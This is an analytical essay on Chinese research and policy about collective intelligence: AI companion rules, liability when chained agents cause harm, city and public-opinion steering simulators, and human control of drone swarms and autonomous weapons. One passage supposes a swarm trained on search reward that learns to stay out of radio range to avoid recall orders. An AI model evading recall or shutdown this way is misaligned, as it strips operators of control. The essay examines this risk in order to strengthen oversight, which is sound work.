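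Identities could help with the problem of one company running many agents under different names, but only if the register connects each agent to its owner.

The clearest binding rules cover humanlike AI services rather than human-machine collectives. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments drew up interim measures on these services, which took effect on July 15, 2026. According to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), providers of AI companions and similar services may not aim to replace users' social lives, control their minds or make them dependent. Providers must remind users that they are dealing with AI, and if a user shows signs of dependence, the reminder must be prominent, such as a pop-up.

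Customer service, work assistants, education and research tools fall outside the measures unless they involve sustained emotional interaction. Most agents that write code, trade or coordinate deliveries are therefore exempt. The measures quickly affected the services they do cover. In early July, Wency Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that ByteDance and Alibaba were disabling humanlike custom agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps before the deadline. Companies evidently respond when a rule is legally binding and names them as responsible.

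| Document | Does it bind? | Who is responsible? | Groups of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance principles, 2019 | No | Developers, users and recipients of AI services | No specific rule |
| Ethical norms, 2021 | No | Humans, ultimately | No specific rule |
| Safety governance framework 2.0 (2025) and 3.0 (2026) | No | Those who develop, deploy and use AI | Version 3.0 covers risks from AI agents |
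| Agent connection standard, 2026 | Probably not | Depends on whom each identity leads back to | Yes, the connections between agents |
| Measures on humanlike services, 2026 | Yes | The provider | No, they concern a service and its user |

### Who pays when a group causes harm?

The Supreme People's Court has since given guidance on liability in an Opinion. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that the Opinion takes a fault-based approach to generative AI that exists only as software. The provider is liable only if it was at fault, so someone harmed by the AI must prove more than the harm itself. According to the official commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to that of users. Courts are to apply a stricter standard to AI with a physical body, such as a robot.

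Requiring more care when agents have more autonomy is a good start for collectives, because a company that lets its agents act unattended has more control over the risk than the customer who switched them on.

A group of agents from different companies is a harder case. Suppose one company's agent writes a change to a shop's database, a second company's agent reviews it and a third company's agent installs it. The writing agent leaves a safety check to the reviewer, as its instructions allow. The reviewing agent checks only for security flaws, as its provider advertises, and the installing agent installs whatever the reviewer has approved. The change deletes the shop's customer records, even though each agent does what its provider promised.

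The shop can easily prove harm, but to prove fault it would have to show that at least one of the three companies took too little care, and each can point to the other two. Article 1172 of China's Civil Code covers people who separately commit wrongs that cause the same damage. Each pays for their own share, or all pay equally if nobody can determine the shares. This rule divides liability among wrongdoers, so it does not help a victim who cannot show that anyone did wrong.

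One solution would be to give whoever connected the agents a duty of care for the combination. That person or company chose the three products and could have tested them together. If the shop connected them itself, it may be at fault. That seems fair for a large retailer with its own engineers, but harsh for a corner store that followed an online platform's instructions. In the corner store's case, the platform would be a better candidate for the duty.

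In its 2020 task on AI security, the ministry asked for certification procedures and for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has a certain property. The targets apply to individual models and systems that contain AI components. All three agents in the example could pass such tests separately, because the fault lies in what each assumes about the others.

An open-source project's history records who proposed, reviewed and merged each change, so an investigator can usually find the decision that went wrong and who made it. But open-source licenses commonly disclaim liability, so those harmed may not be able to make that person pay. Few volunteers would agree to merge code if they had to pay for every resulting loss. A foundation such as the Apache Software Foundation at least gives outsiders an organization to approach, with officers and a board. A collective of agents that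 strangers have connected over the Internet may have neither a foundation nor a shared record.

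## How is the approach applied to cities and the public?

In their 2024 study, Wu and colleagues apply crowd intelligence to city residents as well as open-source volunteers. Volunteers choose to join a project and can leave when they like, whereas residents have not joined anything and have to move house to leave.

Wu and colleagues start from the sharing economy, in which platforms match spare cars, rooms and labor with customers. A ride-hailing platform, for example, tracks where its drivers and passengers are and can change prices to bring them together. Wu and colleagues see the same pattern in "social governance" (社会治理), the Chinese term for how authorities manage public life and keep order. But unlike a ride-hailing passenger, who has at least accepted the platform's terms, someone who walks past a street sensor has not agreed to any.

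### The city loop

For cities, Wu and colleagues adapt their general loop of perception, cognition, decision and action. It has four steps if profiling, which they treat as part of sensing, counts separately:

1. **Sensing.** Networked devices collect data from people's daily life and work. Incentives encourage people to report their real transactions and behavior as well.
2. **Profiling.** Software sorts the participants into types and builds a portrait of how each one behaves.
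3. **Prediction.** From these records over time, software infers who interacts with whom. It combines the resulting network with past movements to forecast what the group will do.
4. **Intervention.** Planners use the forecast to match supply with demand, schedule tasks or change incentives.

The third step is harder than it sounds because two neighbors who both stay home on the same day may have influenced each other, or they may both have been avoiding the rain. If it was the rain, paying one of them to go out would not lead the other to go out too.

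### Can incentives clear a traffic jam?

In the traffic case, Wu and colleagues model travelers as agents with different habits, whereas older simulations gave all travelers the same habits. At rush hour, the system offers drivers on crowded roads incentives to take another route or travel at another time, and it adjusts the offers as drivers respond.

An example with illustrative figures shows what this could achieve. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between a side road that always takes 30 minutes and a main road that takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 40 cars. Drivers will choose the main road until it is no faster than the side road, at 800 cars, so everyone spends 30 minutes. If only 400 drivers took the main road, it would take 20 minutes and the average trip would fall by 13% to 26 minutes, the lowest average possible.

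To keep 600 drivers on the side road, the city has to make up for the ten minutes each could save by switching. If a minute is worth one yuan to everyone, it can pay each of them 10 yuan a day, for a total of 6,000. It could instead charge the 400 main-road drivers 10 yuan each and collect 4,000. Traffic is the same either way, but drivers gain nothing from the charge unless the city returns the money.

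Profiling makes the reward cheaper. If half of the 600 would accept 5 yuan, a system that can identify them can pay 4,500 yuan in total instead of 6,000. They would then receive less than the others for the same detour, probably without knowing it. Wu and colleagues want incentives based on a model of individual behavior, but they do not discuss whether unequal offers are fair.

Wu and colleagues write that crowd intelligence can cut average commutes in large city clusters by 20% to 30%, raise transport capacity between the cities by 30% to 50%, and save more than a trillion yuan in logistics costs. They describe no trial or calculation behind these projections.

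The researchers' system closest to practice is JD Logistics' simulation of a delivery network with more than 50,000 nodes and six million routes. The scale is impressive, but drivers, unlike parcels, change their plans when someone reroutes them, and a faster main road may attract people who now take the train.

### Guiding emotion in an epidemic

The epidemic case gives the state a larger role. Wu and colleagues propose an early-warning system that combines data on population, traffic, weather and disease, covering hundreds of millions of people. During an outbreak, health, police and transport departments would use federated learning to jointly screen for cases and trace infections without pooling their raw records. Other models would forecast how people move and how the disease spreads.

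Wu and colleagues also want to model what the public thinks. They suggest opinion dynamics, a family of models of how people influence one another's views, to support decisions on "guiding public emotion" (公众情绪引导). They do not specify a model, but a simple one shows the idea. Suppose each person's worry, on a scale from 0 to 10, is tomorrow 80% of today's average and 20% of the level that official messages convey:

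worry tomorrow = 0.8 × average worry today + 0.2 × official level

If people's worry starts at 9 and the official level is 4, their worry falls to 8 after one day, 7.2 after two and about 4.5 after ten. This helps if 4 reflects the real danger, but if officials chose 4 to hide a mistake, people would take too few precautions.

Chen and colleagues, who proposed "intelligent group systems" for epidemic control in 2021, were more cautious about what AI could do. They wrote that it had not yet helped to find how the coronavirus spread or where it came from, because there was too little data. Other obstacles they listed were people deliberately concealing information and the difficulty of timing an intervention. More surveillance might increase concealment, since people have more reason to hide an infection if reporting it brings the police into their affairs.

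### Watching for "social risk"

In 2020, the science ministry (科技部) requested a system to monitor society through public information. Task 2.6 covered risk perception and decision-making in complex social information networks. Its targets were to:

- collect and combine information in more than 20 languages from 100,000 public sources
- build a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them, with about ten million nodes and a hundred million links
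- develop at least 100 models for perceiving social risks and making decisions
- analyze social networks with around ten billion links, and answer searches of networks with about ten million nodes within minutes
- apply the system at scale in at least two fields, for warning of major social risks and making decisions about them

The ministry did not define "social risk", which could mean a bank run, a false rumor about a vaccine or a justified protest. It also set no target for accuracy, and at this scale even a good detector can wrongly flag many people. For example, if 1,000 of ten million accounts are spreading a dangerous rumor and software classifies 99% of each group correctly, it will flag 990 of those accounts and 99,990 innocent ones. Less than 1% of the flagged accounts would be spreading the rumor.

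In the same call, the ministry required researchers on task 4.5, which concerns hospitals, to inform the patients whose habits they monitored and obtain their agreement. Task 2.6 has no such condition. Its sources are public, which is a partial defense, but a person who posts a comment for strangers to read has not agreed to let a hundred models analyze it.

In *Towards efficient optimization of multi-agent social simulation via large language models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe that most studies detect harmful content passively. They aim instead to optimize "opinion guidance" proactively during major events, when they believe misinformation and extreme emotions threaten "mainstream values and public trust". Protecting mainstream values is quite different from protecting public trust, because a view can be outside the mainstream and still be true.

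### Tsinghua's AgentSociety

Officials could test an intervention on a simulated population before using it on real people. In *AgentSociety*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025) built such a population at Tsinghua University with more than 10,000 agents, each played by a large language model. Each agent has a fixed profile, which includes age, education and personality, and a changing state, which includes emotions, money and relationships. Agents plan according to their needs. A hungry agent, for instance, compares prices at a grocery store and goes home to cook. The agents live in a simulated city with roads, an economy and a social network.

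Each simulated agent has about 490 interactions a day, but only nine are messages to other agents. Around 466 are requests for information about the city.

Piao and colleagues ran five sets of experiments and compared some of the results with real events:

| Experiment | What they simulated | Comparison with real data |
|---|---|---|
| Polarization | A debate on gun control, with and without persuasive messages | No measured opinions |
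| Inflammatory messages | Hundreds of agents reacting to a scandal in Xuzhou | Only a general match with earlier research on how such messages spread |
| Basic income | Texas residents receiving $1,000 a month | Consumption rose and depression fell, as in a real trial |
| Hurricane Dorian, 2019 | 1,000 residents of Columbia, South Carolina | Daily trips over nine days followed a similar pattern, with differences at the storm's peak |
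| Low-carbon travel | 200 residents of Beijing | Census data for the makeup of the population, but no real travel choices |

The hurricane test is the best of these because it compares a series of simulated measurements with real ones. However, Piao and colleagues rescaled the trips before comparing them, so the results match in pattern but not necessarily in the number of trips. Most people would also guess that travel falls during a hurricane and recovers afterwards.

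The basic income test is weaker because it checks only the direction of two changes, and random guesses would get both right one time in four. The language model's training data may also have included reports of the trial. Neither test shows that the simulator can forecast the effect of an untried policy, which is what an official would most want from it. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026), which cites AgentSociety, expresses a more general doubt in its title.

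The Beijing experiment comes closest to steering a city. Six research teams competed to make its agents travel in less polluting ways. Each team could talk to a limited number of agents for free, put up posters for 1,000 units of money each or address the whole city for 10,000, within a budget of 100,000. All six teams reduced emissions the following day. Messages that appealed to agents' own sense of duty generally worked better than messages about what others expected of them. If this holds for people, a government would gain more by changing what residents believe is right than by telling them what to do, and that influence would be harder for them to notice.

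The Xuzhou experiment raises the same concern more sharply. In January 2022, a video showed a woman chained by the neck in a village near Xuzhou. Local officials first denied that she was a victim of trafficking. After weeks of public anger, a provincial investigation found that traffickers had sold her.

Piao and colleagues seeded their network with emotional, selective messages about the case and tested two ways for a platform to contain them. One suspends accounts that repeatedly share inflammatory content, and the other cuts the connection between two accounts when such content passes between them. Suspension contained the messages better and calmed the agents more.

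Piao and colleagues measured only how far messages spread and how strong emotions became. When they interviewed the agents, many said they had shared the messages out of sympathy or duty and wanted institutions to respond. In the real case, this kind of pressure helped to expose a crime. The researchers counted less sharing and calmer users as success, so their experiment could not measure the loss of that pressure.

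Piao and colleagues promote AgentSociety to policymakers as a way to test policies and manage crises, but they name no government that uses it. In *大型社会模拟器* (2026), an article on developing and validating such simulators, Piao and Li still describe its value for rehearsing policy and public opinion as "potential" (潜在价值).

### The Wuhan social simulator

The other large project has closer ties to a government. The PKU-Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence opened in November 2022 with the Wuhan municipal government's approval, according to Peking University's *PKU-Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its chief scientist is Zhu Songchun, a computer vision researcher who previously worked at the University of California, Los Angeles.

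The institute released its Large Social Simulator 1.0 in October 2024. The reporter He Liang, in Science and Technology Daily (2024), described it as a system in which crowd intelligence emerges from interactions among huge numbers of agents, and listed internet security governance and traffic simulation among its uses.

In *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025), the institute says the simulator reproduces Optics Valley, a high-tech district of about 518 square kilometers. It uses data about 1.18 million people, with identifying details removed. The agents represent citizens, organizations such as companies and schools, and governments. Each has its own way of thinking, abilities and values. Zhu contrasts this design with language models, which in his view mainly imitate human behavior.

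Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, brought the project wider attention abroad with *Wuhan's AI Development*. They describe Wuhan as a test bed for a system that would optimize production and supervise social interaction, and they expect the government to extend it across China if it succeeds. They quote Zhu on using the simulator for early warning and monitoring population flow.

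Some of their evidence only weakly supports their conclusions. They cite a guide from the National Natural Science Foundation as confirmation of state backing, but the passage they quote is a general call for credible multi-agent simulations and does not mention Wuhan. They also treat AgentSociety as further work on the same simulator. Tsinghua does support the Wuhan project, but AgentSociety runs on language models, which Zhu contrasts with his own approach, so it is more likely a related project than a new version.

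It is unclear how well the Wuhan simulator works. In its account, the institute does not compare the simulator's forecasts with what happened in Optics Valley. Zhu calls the project a partnership with "real-world urban development", and the institute describes the local government as highly supportive. But neither the institute nor Hannas and colleagues name a decision that officials have made using the simulator. Public evidence therefore supports calling it a government-backed experiment, but not yet a working tool of government.

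### Steering without consent

Hannas and colleagues object that such systems carry the Communist Party's values and would watch residents and shape their behavior. They find it hard to imagine a result compatible with freedom of choice and expression.

People are under political control if they cannot refuse the steering, may not notice it and have nobody to appeal to, even when the goal is good. This objection holds however good the Wuhan simulator is. The risk is greatest when the same authority chooses the goal, decides which speech is harmful and judges the results.

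Wu and colleagues argue for the approach on grounds of public safety, efficiency and privacy. They want governments to have one platform for monitoring, forecasting and response, because epidemics, floods and typhoons require quick decisions. One could add that asking each person for consent is unworkable in an outbreak, because one person's refusal can endanger others. In everyday traffic, the benefit is shorter trips. Federated learning and encryption are meant to provide these benefits without exposing personal data.

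The safety argument is strong for emergencies but weaker for permanent systems. Systems built for an emergency can also outlast it, and they are easily put to other uses. Covid health codes, which did not come from the crowd intelligence program, are an example. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the codes of more than 1,300 bank customers red, restricting their movements, when some of them planned to protest over frozen deposits. The city later punished five officials.

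Privacy protection limits who can read the data, but not how anyone uses the result. The police could still apply a jointly trained model to their own records to pick out individuals.

China's Personal Information Protection Law offers some protection. Authorities can process personal data without consent in a public health emergency or when their legal duties require it, but people are entitled to an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them, and can refuse decisions that a machine makes alone. A driver who is denied a discount could try to invoke these rights, but someone whose feed was adjusted to show fewer angry posts would not know there was a decision to contest.

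Western governments and companies steer people too. Stockholm tested a congestion charge in the first half of 2006, and traffic into and out of the center fell by about a fifth. The city's residents then voted narrowly to keep it. In March 2020, scientific advisers suggested that the British government use hard-hitting emotional messages to make complacent people feel more threatened by Covid. For one week in 2012, Facebook changed how many positive and negative posts nearly 700,000 users saw, to find out whether this affected their mood. The effect was very small, and the users had not specifically agreed to take part.

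Much the same objection applies to the Facebook experiment as to the Chinese proposals for guiding emotion, though a company and a state have different powers. Stockholm's charge is the better model for Wu and colleagues' traffic scheme, because the city published the price, measured the effect and let residents decide. Guiding emotion openly is harder, because a campaign to calm people may lose some of its effect once they know about it, whereas drivers have to know about a road charge for it to change their routes. Officials therefore have a reason to keep such a campaign quiet.

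## How are drone and robot swarms kept under human direction?

Engineers write the rules that drones in a swarm follow, so directing them raises no question of consent. But one person cannot fly a hundred aircraft. Most of the drones have to respond to each other, so an order given to a few must spread to the rest. Human direction depends on how fast the order spreads and on what the drones do when it doesn't reach them.

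### Steering by local rules

The classic way to coordinate a swarm is to imitate birds. In Craig Reynolds's 1987 flock simulation, one of the three rules is that each bird matches its neighbors' motion. In 1995 the physicist Tamás Vicsek and colleagues built a model from that rule alone. Their particles all move at the same speed, and at each step every particle turns to the average direction of those within a certain distance, with some random error. If the error is small and the particles are close enough together, they end up moving the same way without a leader. Wu and colleagues cite both models as guides for designing artificial swarms.

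An operator can steer such a group by taking over one member. Suppose six drones all receive one another's headings. Five of them fly freely at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, and an operator holds the sixth at 90. At each step, every free drone turns to the average of all six headings:

- first step: (0 + 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 90) / 6 = 31.7 degrees
- second step: (5 × 31.7 + 90) / 6 = 41.4 degrees

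The free drones' average heading therefore moves from 20 to 31.7 and then 41.4 degrees. The gap to 90 falls from 70 to 58.3 and then 48.6. It shrinks by a sixth each time because the operator controls one of the six headings in the average, so after n steps it is 70 × (5/6)ⁿ. After 15 steps the free drones are within five degrees of the operator's heading. (An ordinary average works here because the headings are fairly close. Vicsek's model averages directions as arrows, since otherwise drones at 350 and 10 degrees would both turn to 180.)

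The operator's influence weakens as the swarm grows. If the operator holds one drone out of 100 on the ordered heading, the gap between that heading and the rest of the swarm's shrinks by only 1% per step and takes 263 steps to narrow to five degrees. Holding ten drones cuts this to 26 steps. Real drones usually receive signals only from their nearest neighbors, so an order takes even longer to spread across the swarm.

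Delays in receiving orders leave the drones further off course. Suppose the operator changes the order from 90 degrees to 0 after the second step. If the sixth drone receives the new order at once, the others will be at 24 degrees three steps later. If the order takes three steps to arrive, the others will be at 62 degrees by then, because they will have kept turning the wrong way.

A lost link can be harder to notice. If the sixth drone drops out after the second step, the other five keep averaging their own headings and stay at 41.4 degrees indefinitely. They look coordinated from the ground, but nobody is steering them. If the operator loses contact with the sixth drone while it is still flying at 90 degrees, the rest will turn to that heading too, and no later order can change their course. The rule also doesn't distinguish between an operator and an enemy who has taken over a drone.

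Bird-like rules are still popular. He Ming, Duan Haibin and colleagues (2024), in *无人机仿鸟群协同控制发展现状及关键技术*, call them an important way to coordinate drones. They also propose controlling "phase transitions" in behavior (行为相变), presumably the sudden changes in which a whole flock switches from one pattern of movement to another. These transitions matter for human direction because Vicsek's particles lose their common heading once the random error passes a certain level. A jammer that makes sensors slightly less accurate could therefore have little effect until the error passes that level, and then scatter the swarm.

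### From fixed rules to learned behavior

Wu and colleagues consider the bird-inspired approach simple and reliable, but only where the setting is fairly fixed and the swarm has a single kind of task. When the surroundings change, the tasks vary or the machines differ, they find that these swarms have too little autonomy and adapt poorly. For example, the averaging rule gets six drones to fly in the same direction, but a search team needs them to fly in different directions, and a team of drones and ground vehicles cannot share one heading. An engineer could write a new rule for each case, but could not cover cases that no one had anticipated.

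They therefore turn to multi-agent reinforcement learning. Each machine has a policy, often a neural network, that turns what the machine senses into an action. Training, usually in simulation, adjusts these policies to earn more reward. A swarm trained this way can learn to divide up a search area without anyone writing rules for how to do it. Hao, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe the same change in the title of their review of cooperation between flying and ground robots, *从规则驱动到群智涌现* ("From rule-driven to collective intelligence emergence").

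A trained network is likely to be less predictable than the averaging rule. With the rule, an engineer can calculate before takeoff that 15 steps will be enough. A trained network has no such formula, so the engineer has to rely on trials. If 300 trials pass without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), and that limit holds only for conditions like those in the trials.

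The reward can also undermine the operator's control. Suppose a swarm earns a point for every hectare it searches. A recall order ends the search, so the swarm stops earning points. If training doesn't penalize missed recalls, the drones may learn to search where radio reception is poor, even though nobody intended this.

One remedy is to let the machines learn how to divide up the work but give them fixed rules, which training cannot change, for stopping, returning and staying out of forbidden areas. Wu and colleagues do not discuss this split. They envision future swarms in which language models handle high-level planning and task allocation. Operators could then give orders more easily, in ordinary words, but a vague order would leave more to the model's interpretation.

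### The 2020 swarm task

The megaproject's main request for swarms, task 2.4 of the 2020 call, covers both kinds of control. The science ministry (科技部) wanted planning, decision-making and control that are "guidable, trustworthy and evolvable" (可引导、可信任、可进化). Besides the three safety tests, its targets included:

- an open architecture that supports at least 100 nodes and lets them join or leave
- at least three complex task scenarios that change over time
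- a mission by a swarm of at least three kinds of unmanned platform
- sensing that copes with strong interference and changing communication links
- planning and control algorithms that do not depend on the size of the swarm

The architecture only has to "support" 100 nodes, so a team could arguably meet that target partly in simulation. Chen and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment that combined 24 physical robots with 100,000 virtual ones.

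The last target probably refers to computing time, meaning that planning for 200 drones shouldn't take much longer than planning for 100. The six-drone example suggests a second reading that would have been worth adding, that an operator's influence should not weaken as the swarm grows. The ministry set no limit on how long a stop order may take to reach every machine.

"Trustworthy" and "evolvable" are also in tension. Trust in a machine rests largely on tests, and a swarm that keeps learning after its tests becomes somewhat different from the one that passed them. A team could resolve this by testing each new version before use, but that is slow, and the ministry did not ask for it.

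One paper, *Key technologies for autonomous cooperation of unmanned swarm systems in complex environments* (Xiang, Dong and colleagues, 2022), can be tied to this task with some confidence. It acknowledges a megaproject grant whose number begins with 2020, and its abstract repeats much of the task's wording, including decision-making with "guiding, trusting and evolving ability". It reviews methods rather than reporting trials. A public account of the 100 nodes or the three safety tests is harder to find.

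The ministry named only civilian uses for the task. But the review has a co-author from the National University of Defense Technology, and it organizes the field around the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, a concept from air combat. It cites papers on mountain rescue and firefighting as well as on the combat effectiveness of ground-attack drones. Much of the same software would serve both civilian and military uses, since searching a valley for hikers and searching it for soldiers are similar problems.

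The task also required one or two proposals for international standards. In September 2025 the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a professional society, issued its own standard, *无人系统协同感知、决策与控制 总体架构* (2025), on the overall architecture of cooperating unmanned systems. The standard lists autonomy first among its general requirements. No public evidence connects the standard to the funded project.

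### People and machines in one team

The Chinese Academy of Engineering project behind Wu and colleagues' study also produced a companion study, *多机协同智能发展战略研究* (Xue Jianru, Zheng Nanning and colleagues, 2024), which defines "multi-machine collaborative intelligence" (多机协同智能) as a system of two or more autonomous machines whose combined performance exceeds the sum of their separate performances. Xue, the lead author, works on AI and robotics at Xi'an Jiaotong University.

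Drone and robot swarms already work in closed, static settings, but are still at an early stage in open ones. Factory robots that work together need people to readjust them whenever something slightly unexpected happens. Harbin Engineering University ran 50 marine robots together in 2021, but Xue and colleagues count the scheduling method it used among those that struggle with large tasks. Zhejiang University's drones can fly through complex surroundings without a central controller, but the swarm was small and its drones were all of one type.

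Xue and colleagues conclude that machines at any level of intelligence still need people as the "final arbiter of values" (最终价值仲裁者). They therefore want to develop groups of several people and several machines, which they call human-machine group intelligence (人机群组智能). People would contribute experience and intuition, while the machines would contribute sensing and quick local decisions. The uses they foresee include construction in dangerous places, emergency response, aircraft handling on large ships and mixed combat squads.

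For construction, they place the person "on the loop" (人在环路上), meaning that a machine acts unless that person steps in. With a person *in* the loop, the machine waits for approval before it acts. The difference grows with the number of machines. If 100 drones each need one decision a minute and a person takes ten seconds to judge each, approval in advance requires about 17 people. A single supervisor on the loop would have 0.6 seconds per decision, enough to notice that a swarm has gone badly off course but not to check what each drone is doing.

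Their design tries to close this gap by having the machines infer what the commander wants from cues such as speech, movements, visual attention and explicit orders. The system would then adjust its plan. This could save a lot of time when someone is directing an evacuation, but it also makes the record of who decided what less clear, because a supervisor who glances at a building hasn't ordered anything. A wrong guess does little harm when the action is harmless, and the system could ask for confirmation before dangerous actions.

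The study does not explain how the final arbiter would decide. It mentions a mechanism for settling conflicts between people and machines but does not specify when the person's view prevails. It also acknowledges that the field does not yet have a basic theory and that its applications are scattered.

### Ports and farms

Civilian swarms are most advanced in enclosed sites. Wu and colleagues report wide use in logistics and automated container terminals, where driverless vehicles move containers between quay cranes and storage yards. Each crane, vehicle and gate has a software model that tracks it. The system uses these models to predict congestion and to reschedule berths, routes and storage when a machine breaks down or several ships arrive at once.

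Human direction is comparatively easy there. The operator owns all the machines, knows where they are and can keep people out of their way. A container vehicle that loses contact can stop, unlike a drone, which falls if its motors stop. Stopping the vehicle may hold up a ship, but it is unlikely to hurt anyone.

Farms are less controlled, and Wu and colleagues describe farm use as still exploratory. Satellites, drones and cameras would monitor crops, and driverless machines would divide up the fieldwork. They hope to solve poor division of tasks, difficulty adapting when the job changes, and slow responses to faults. A farmer could still stop a tractor, but probably not from several kilometers away if the network fails.

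### China's position on autonomous weapons

Weapons are different because stopping too late can kill people, and an enemy will try to cut the link that makes stopping possible. China set out its most detailed public position in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which it submitted to United Nations talks in Geneva. It proposed to ban "unacceptable" systems and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable system has at least these five characteristics:

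1. It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. It operates without human intervention or control throughout its task.
3. Nobody can terminate its operation once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

An acceptable system may be highly autonomous, but it is always under human control and people can suspend it at any time. It must also comply with the principles of international humanitarian law, such as distinguishing soldiers from civilians.

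The proposed ban is narrow because it covers only weapons with all five characteristics. Hardly any military would want a weapon that it could not stop and that killed regardless of the target. The definition of acceptable systems is also strict, so many weapons may fit neither category. For example, a swarm might keep hunting for tanks after jamming has cut its link to the operator. It would not be acceptable by China's description, because nobody could suspend it. But the ban would not cover it either, because it attacks only tanks and so lacks the fourth characteristic.

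A designer could program the swarm to return home if it receives no signal for, say, 30 seconds. The swarm would then stay closer to the definition of "acceptable", but an enemy could defeat it by jamming the signal. This is probably the hardest trade-off for human control of armed swarms, and the working paper leaves each country to choose its own measures.

Chinese officials have since repeated the general principle. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wants people to remain the "final subject of responsibility" and weapons to stay under human control. In March 2026 a defense ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, objected to letting algorithms make life-and-death decisions, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about the American military's use of AI, so he was partly criticizing a rival. Neither ministry explained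 whether "human control" means that a person approves each target, assigns an area in advance or only needs to be able to call off the attack.

The talks have not settled this either. On November 20, 2026, the weapons convention's member states extended their expert group's work until 2028 but did not agree to negotiate a new protocol, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

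### Who may order a strike?

Officers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) are debating how much authority to give frontline commanders, which bears on how much they might later give machines. The PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, published at least four articles between July and November 2026 on giving frontline commanders more freedom, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026).

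In October, Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin argued that troops miss targets when they must seek approval "level by level". They proposed that a frontline unit's authority widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow afterwards. Major operations would stay under central command. In November, two Air Force researchers described how Ukrainian units use Delta, a system for sharing battlefield data. A unit can strike without further approval if the target is inside its assigned area and a superior has already delegated the authority.

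These articles are about officers, who can still notice that the "tank" is a tractor, refuse to fire and answer for the decision later, even when acting on delegated authority. But giving permission in advance for a fixed area would also suit a swarm well, and the argument from speed applies even more strongly to machines. A military that accepts that argument for officers may find it hard to justify making software wait for approval.

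In the PLA, however, a Communist Party committee oversees major decisions in each unit, and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar. DroneXL reports that American analysts doubt the party will let officers decide for themselves. If it won't, it may be equally reluctant to let drones decide, or it may prefer drones because software has no political views and does what its programmers and superiors have set. It is not yet clear from the public debate which is more likely.

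### What have Chinese swarms shown they can do?

China has recently displayed a lot of unmanned equipment. At the military parade in Beijing on September 3, 2025, the PLA showed robot "wolves" and uncrewed aircraft. On March 25, 2026, state television presented the Atlas drone swarm system, which consists of a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) shows soldiers training alongside robot dogs and drones in August. In November, Hively's *A Chinese team made a big splash with a drone swarm* (2026) covered a world-record underwater swarm of 116 drones.

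A parade shows only that the machines exist. The Atlas presentation and the record are better evidence of coordination, but the organizers chose the time, place and task, and nobody was trying to interfere. The most useful civilian example is from July 2026, when meteorologists used drone swarms to observe Typhoon Noul throughout its landfall. Those conditions weren't arranged in advance, but they didn't include radio jamming.

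The state-owned defense electronics company CETC is itself wary of spectacle. Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, reports on an article by the company's research institute, which warns that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat. It also complains of duplicated projects and hype. The institute rates Chinese swarms on five capabilities:

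| Capability | What CETC considers achieved | What it considers unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Survivability | Swarms of identical drones recover from losses, jamming and broken links | Mixed swarms in areas where an enemy blocks signals |
| Awareness | Drones combine their sensors to find and locate camouflaged targets | Small targets in cluttered surroundings |
| Planning | Large groups of fixed-wing drones change formation and share out tasks | New tactics against an enemy who adapts |
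| Execution | One system covers scouting, strikes and damage assessment | Coordination across air, land and sea |
| Learning | Swarms improve through reinforcement learning and simulated opponents | Fully autonomous learning during a mission |

CETC makes and sells this technology, so the middle column deserves some caution. Xue and colleagues wrote in 2024 that CETC's drones had carried out precise strikes with ground forces in an exercise but had not yet been used in real conditions. The PLA has little recent combat experience that could supply the missing evidence. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026) calls China's study of that war the most systematic by any outside power, but notes that China can learn only so much from a war it is not fighting.

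Human control is not among the five capabilities. The last entry in the table is a step toward the fifth characteristic on China's list of unacceptable weapons, learning beyond what people expect. That alone would not bring such a swarm under the proposed ban, which covers only weapons with all five characteristics, but it would make it harder for a commander to predict what the swarm will do.

Test methods also lag behind. Zhao (赵), Yu (于) and colleagues (2024) find that evaluations of unmanned swarms use unclear indicators, vague standards and outdated techniques. In *多无人系统协同中的人工智能安全探索*, Shi Wen, Chen Jie and colleagues (2021) recommend a national platform for verifying unmanned systems.

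A trial could test human control convincingly without a record number of drones. Testers could jam some of the links, remove a third of the machines, and then order the rest to break off at a moment the swarm's designers do not know in advance. They would publish the time until the last drone breaks off, because an average can look good even if one armed drone keeps flying.

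## Which failures does Chinese research expect, and which has it tested?

Most of what Li and colleagues wrote about failure in their 2017 survey concerns crowds that agree on a wrong answer. They worried more about crowds giving unreliable answers than about crowds escaping control. A wrong answer is harder to detect than a drone that keeps flying after a recall order, because the crowd's members agree with one another and agreement is what the organizer hoped for.

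### Careless workers, liars and copiers

Many bad answers come from workers saving effort. When asked to tag everything in a picture, they tend to scan it and tick a few obvious labels instead of checking each one. Li and colleagues describe a payment rule that encourages workers to answer according to how sure they really are, and studies that let workers skip questions. Other workers are spammers, who answer without looking in order to collect the fee.

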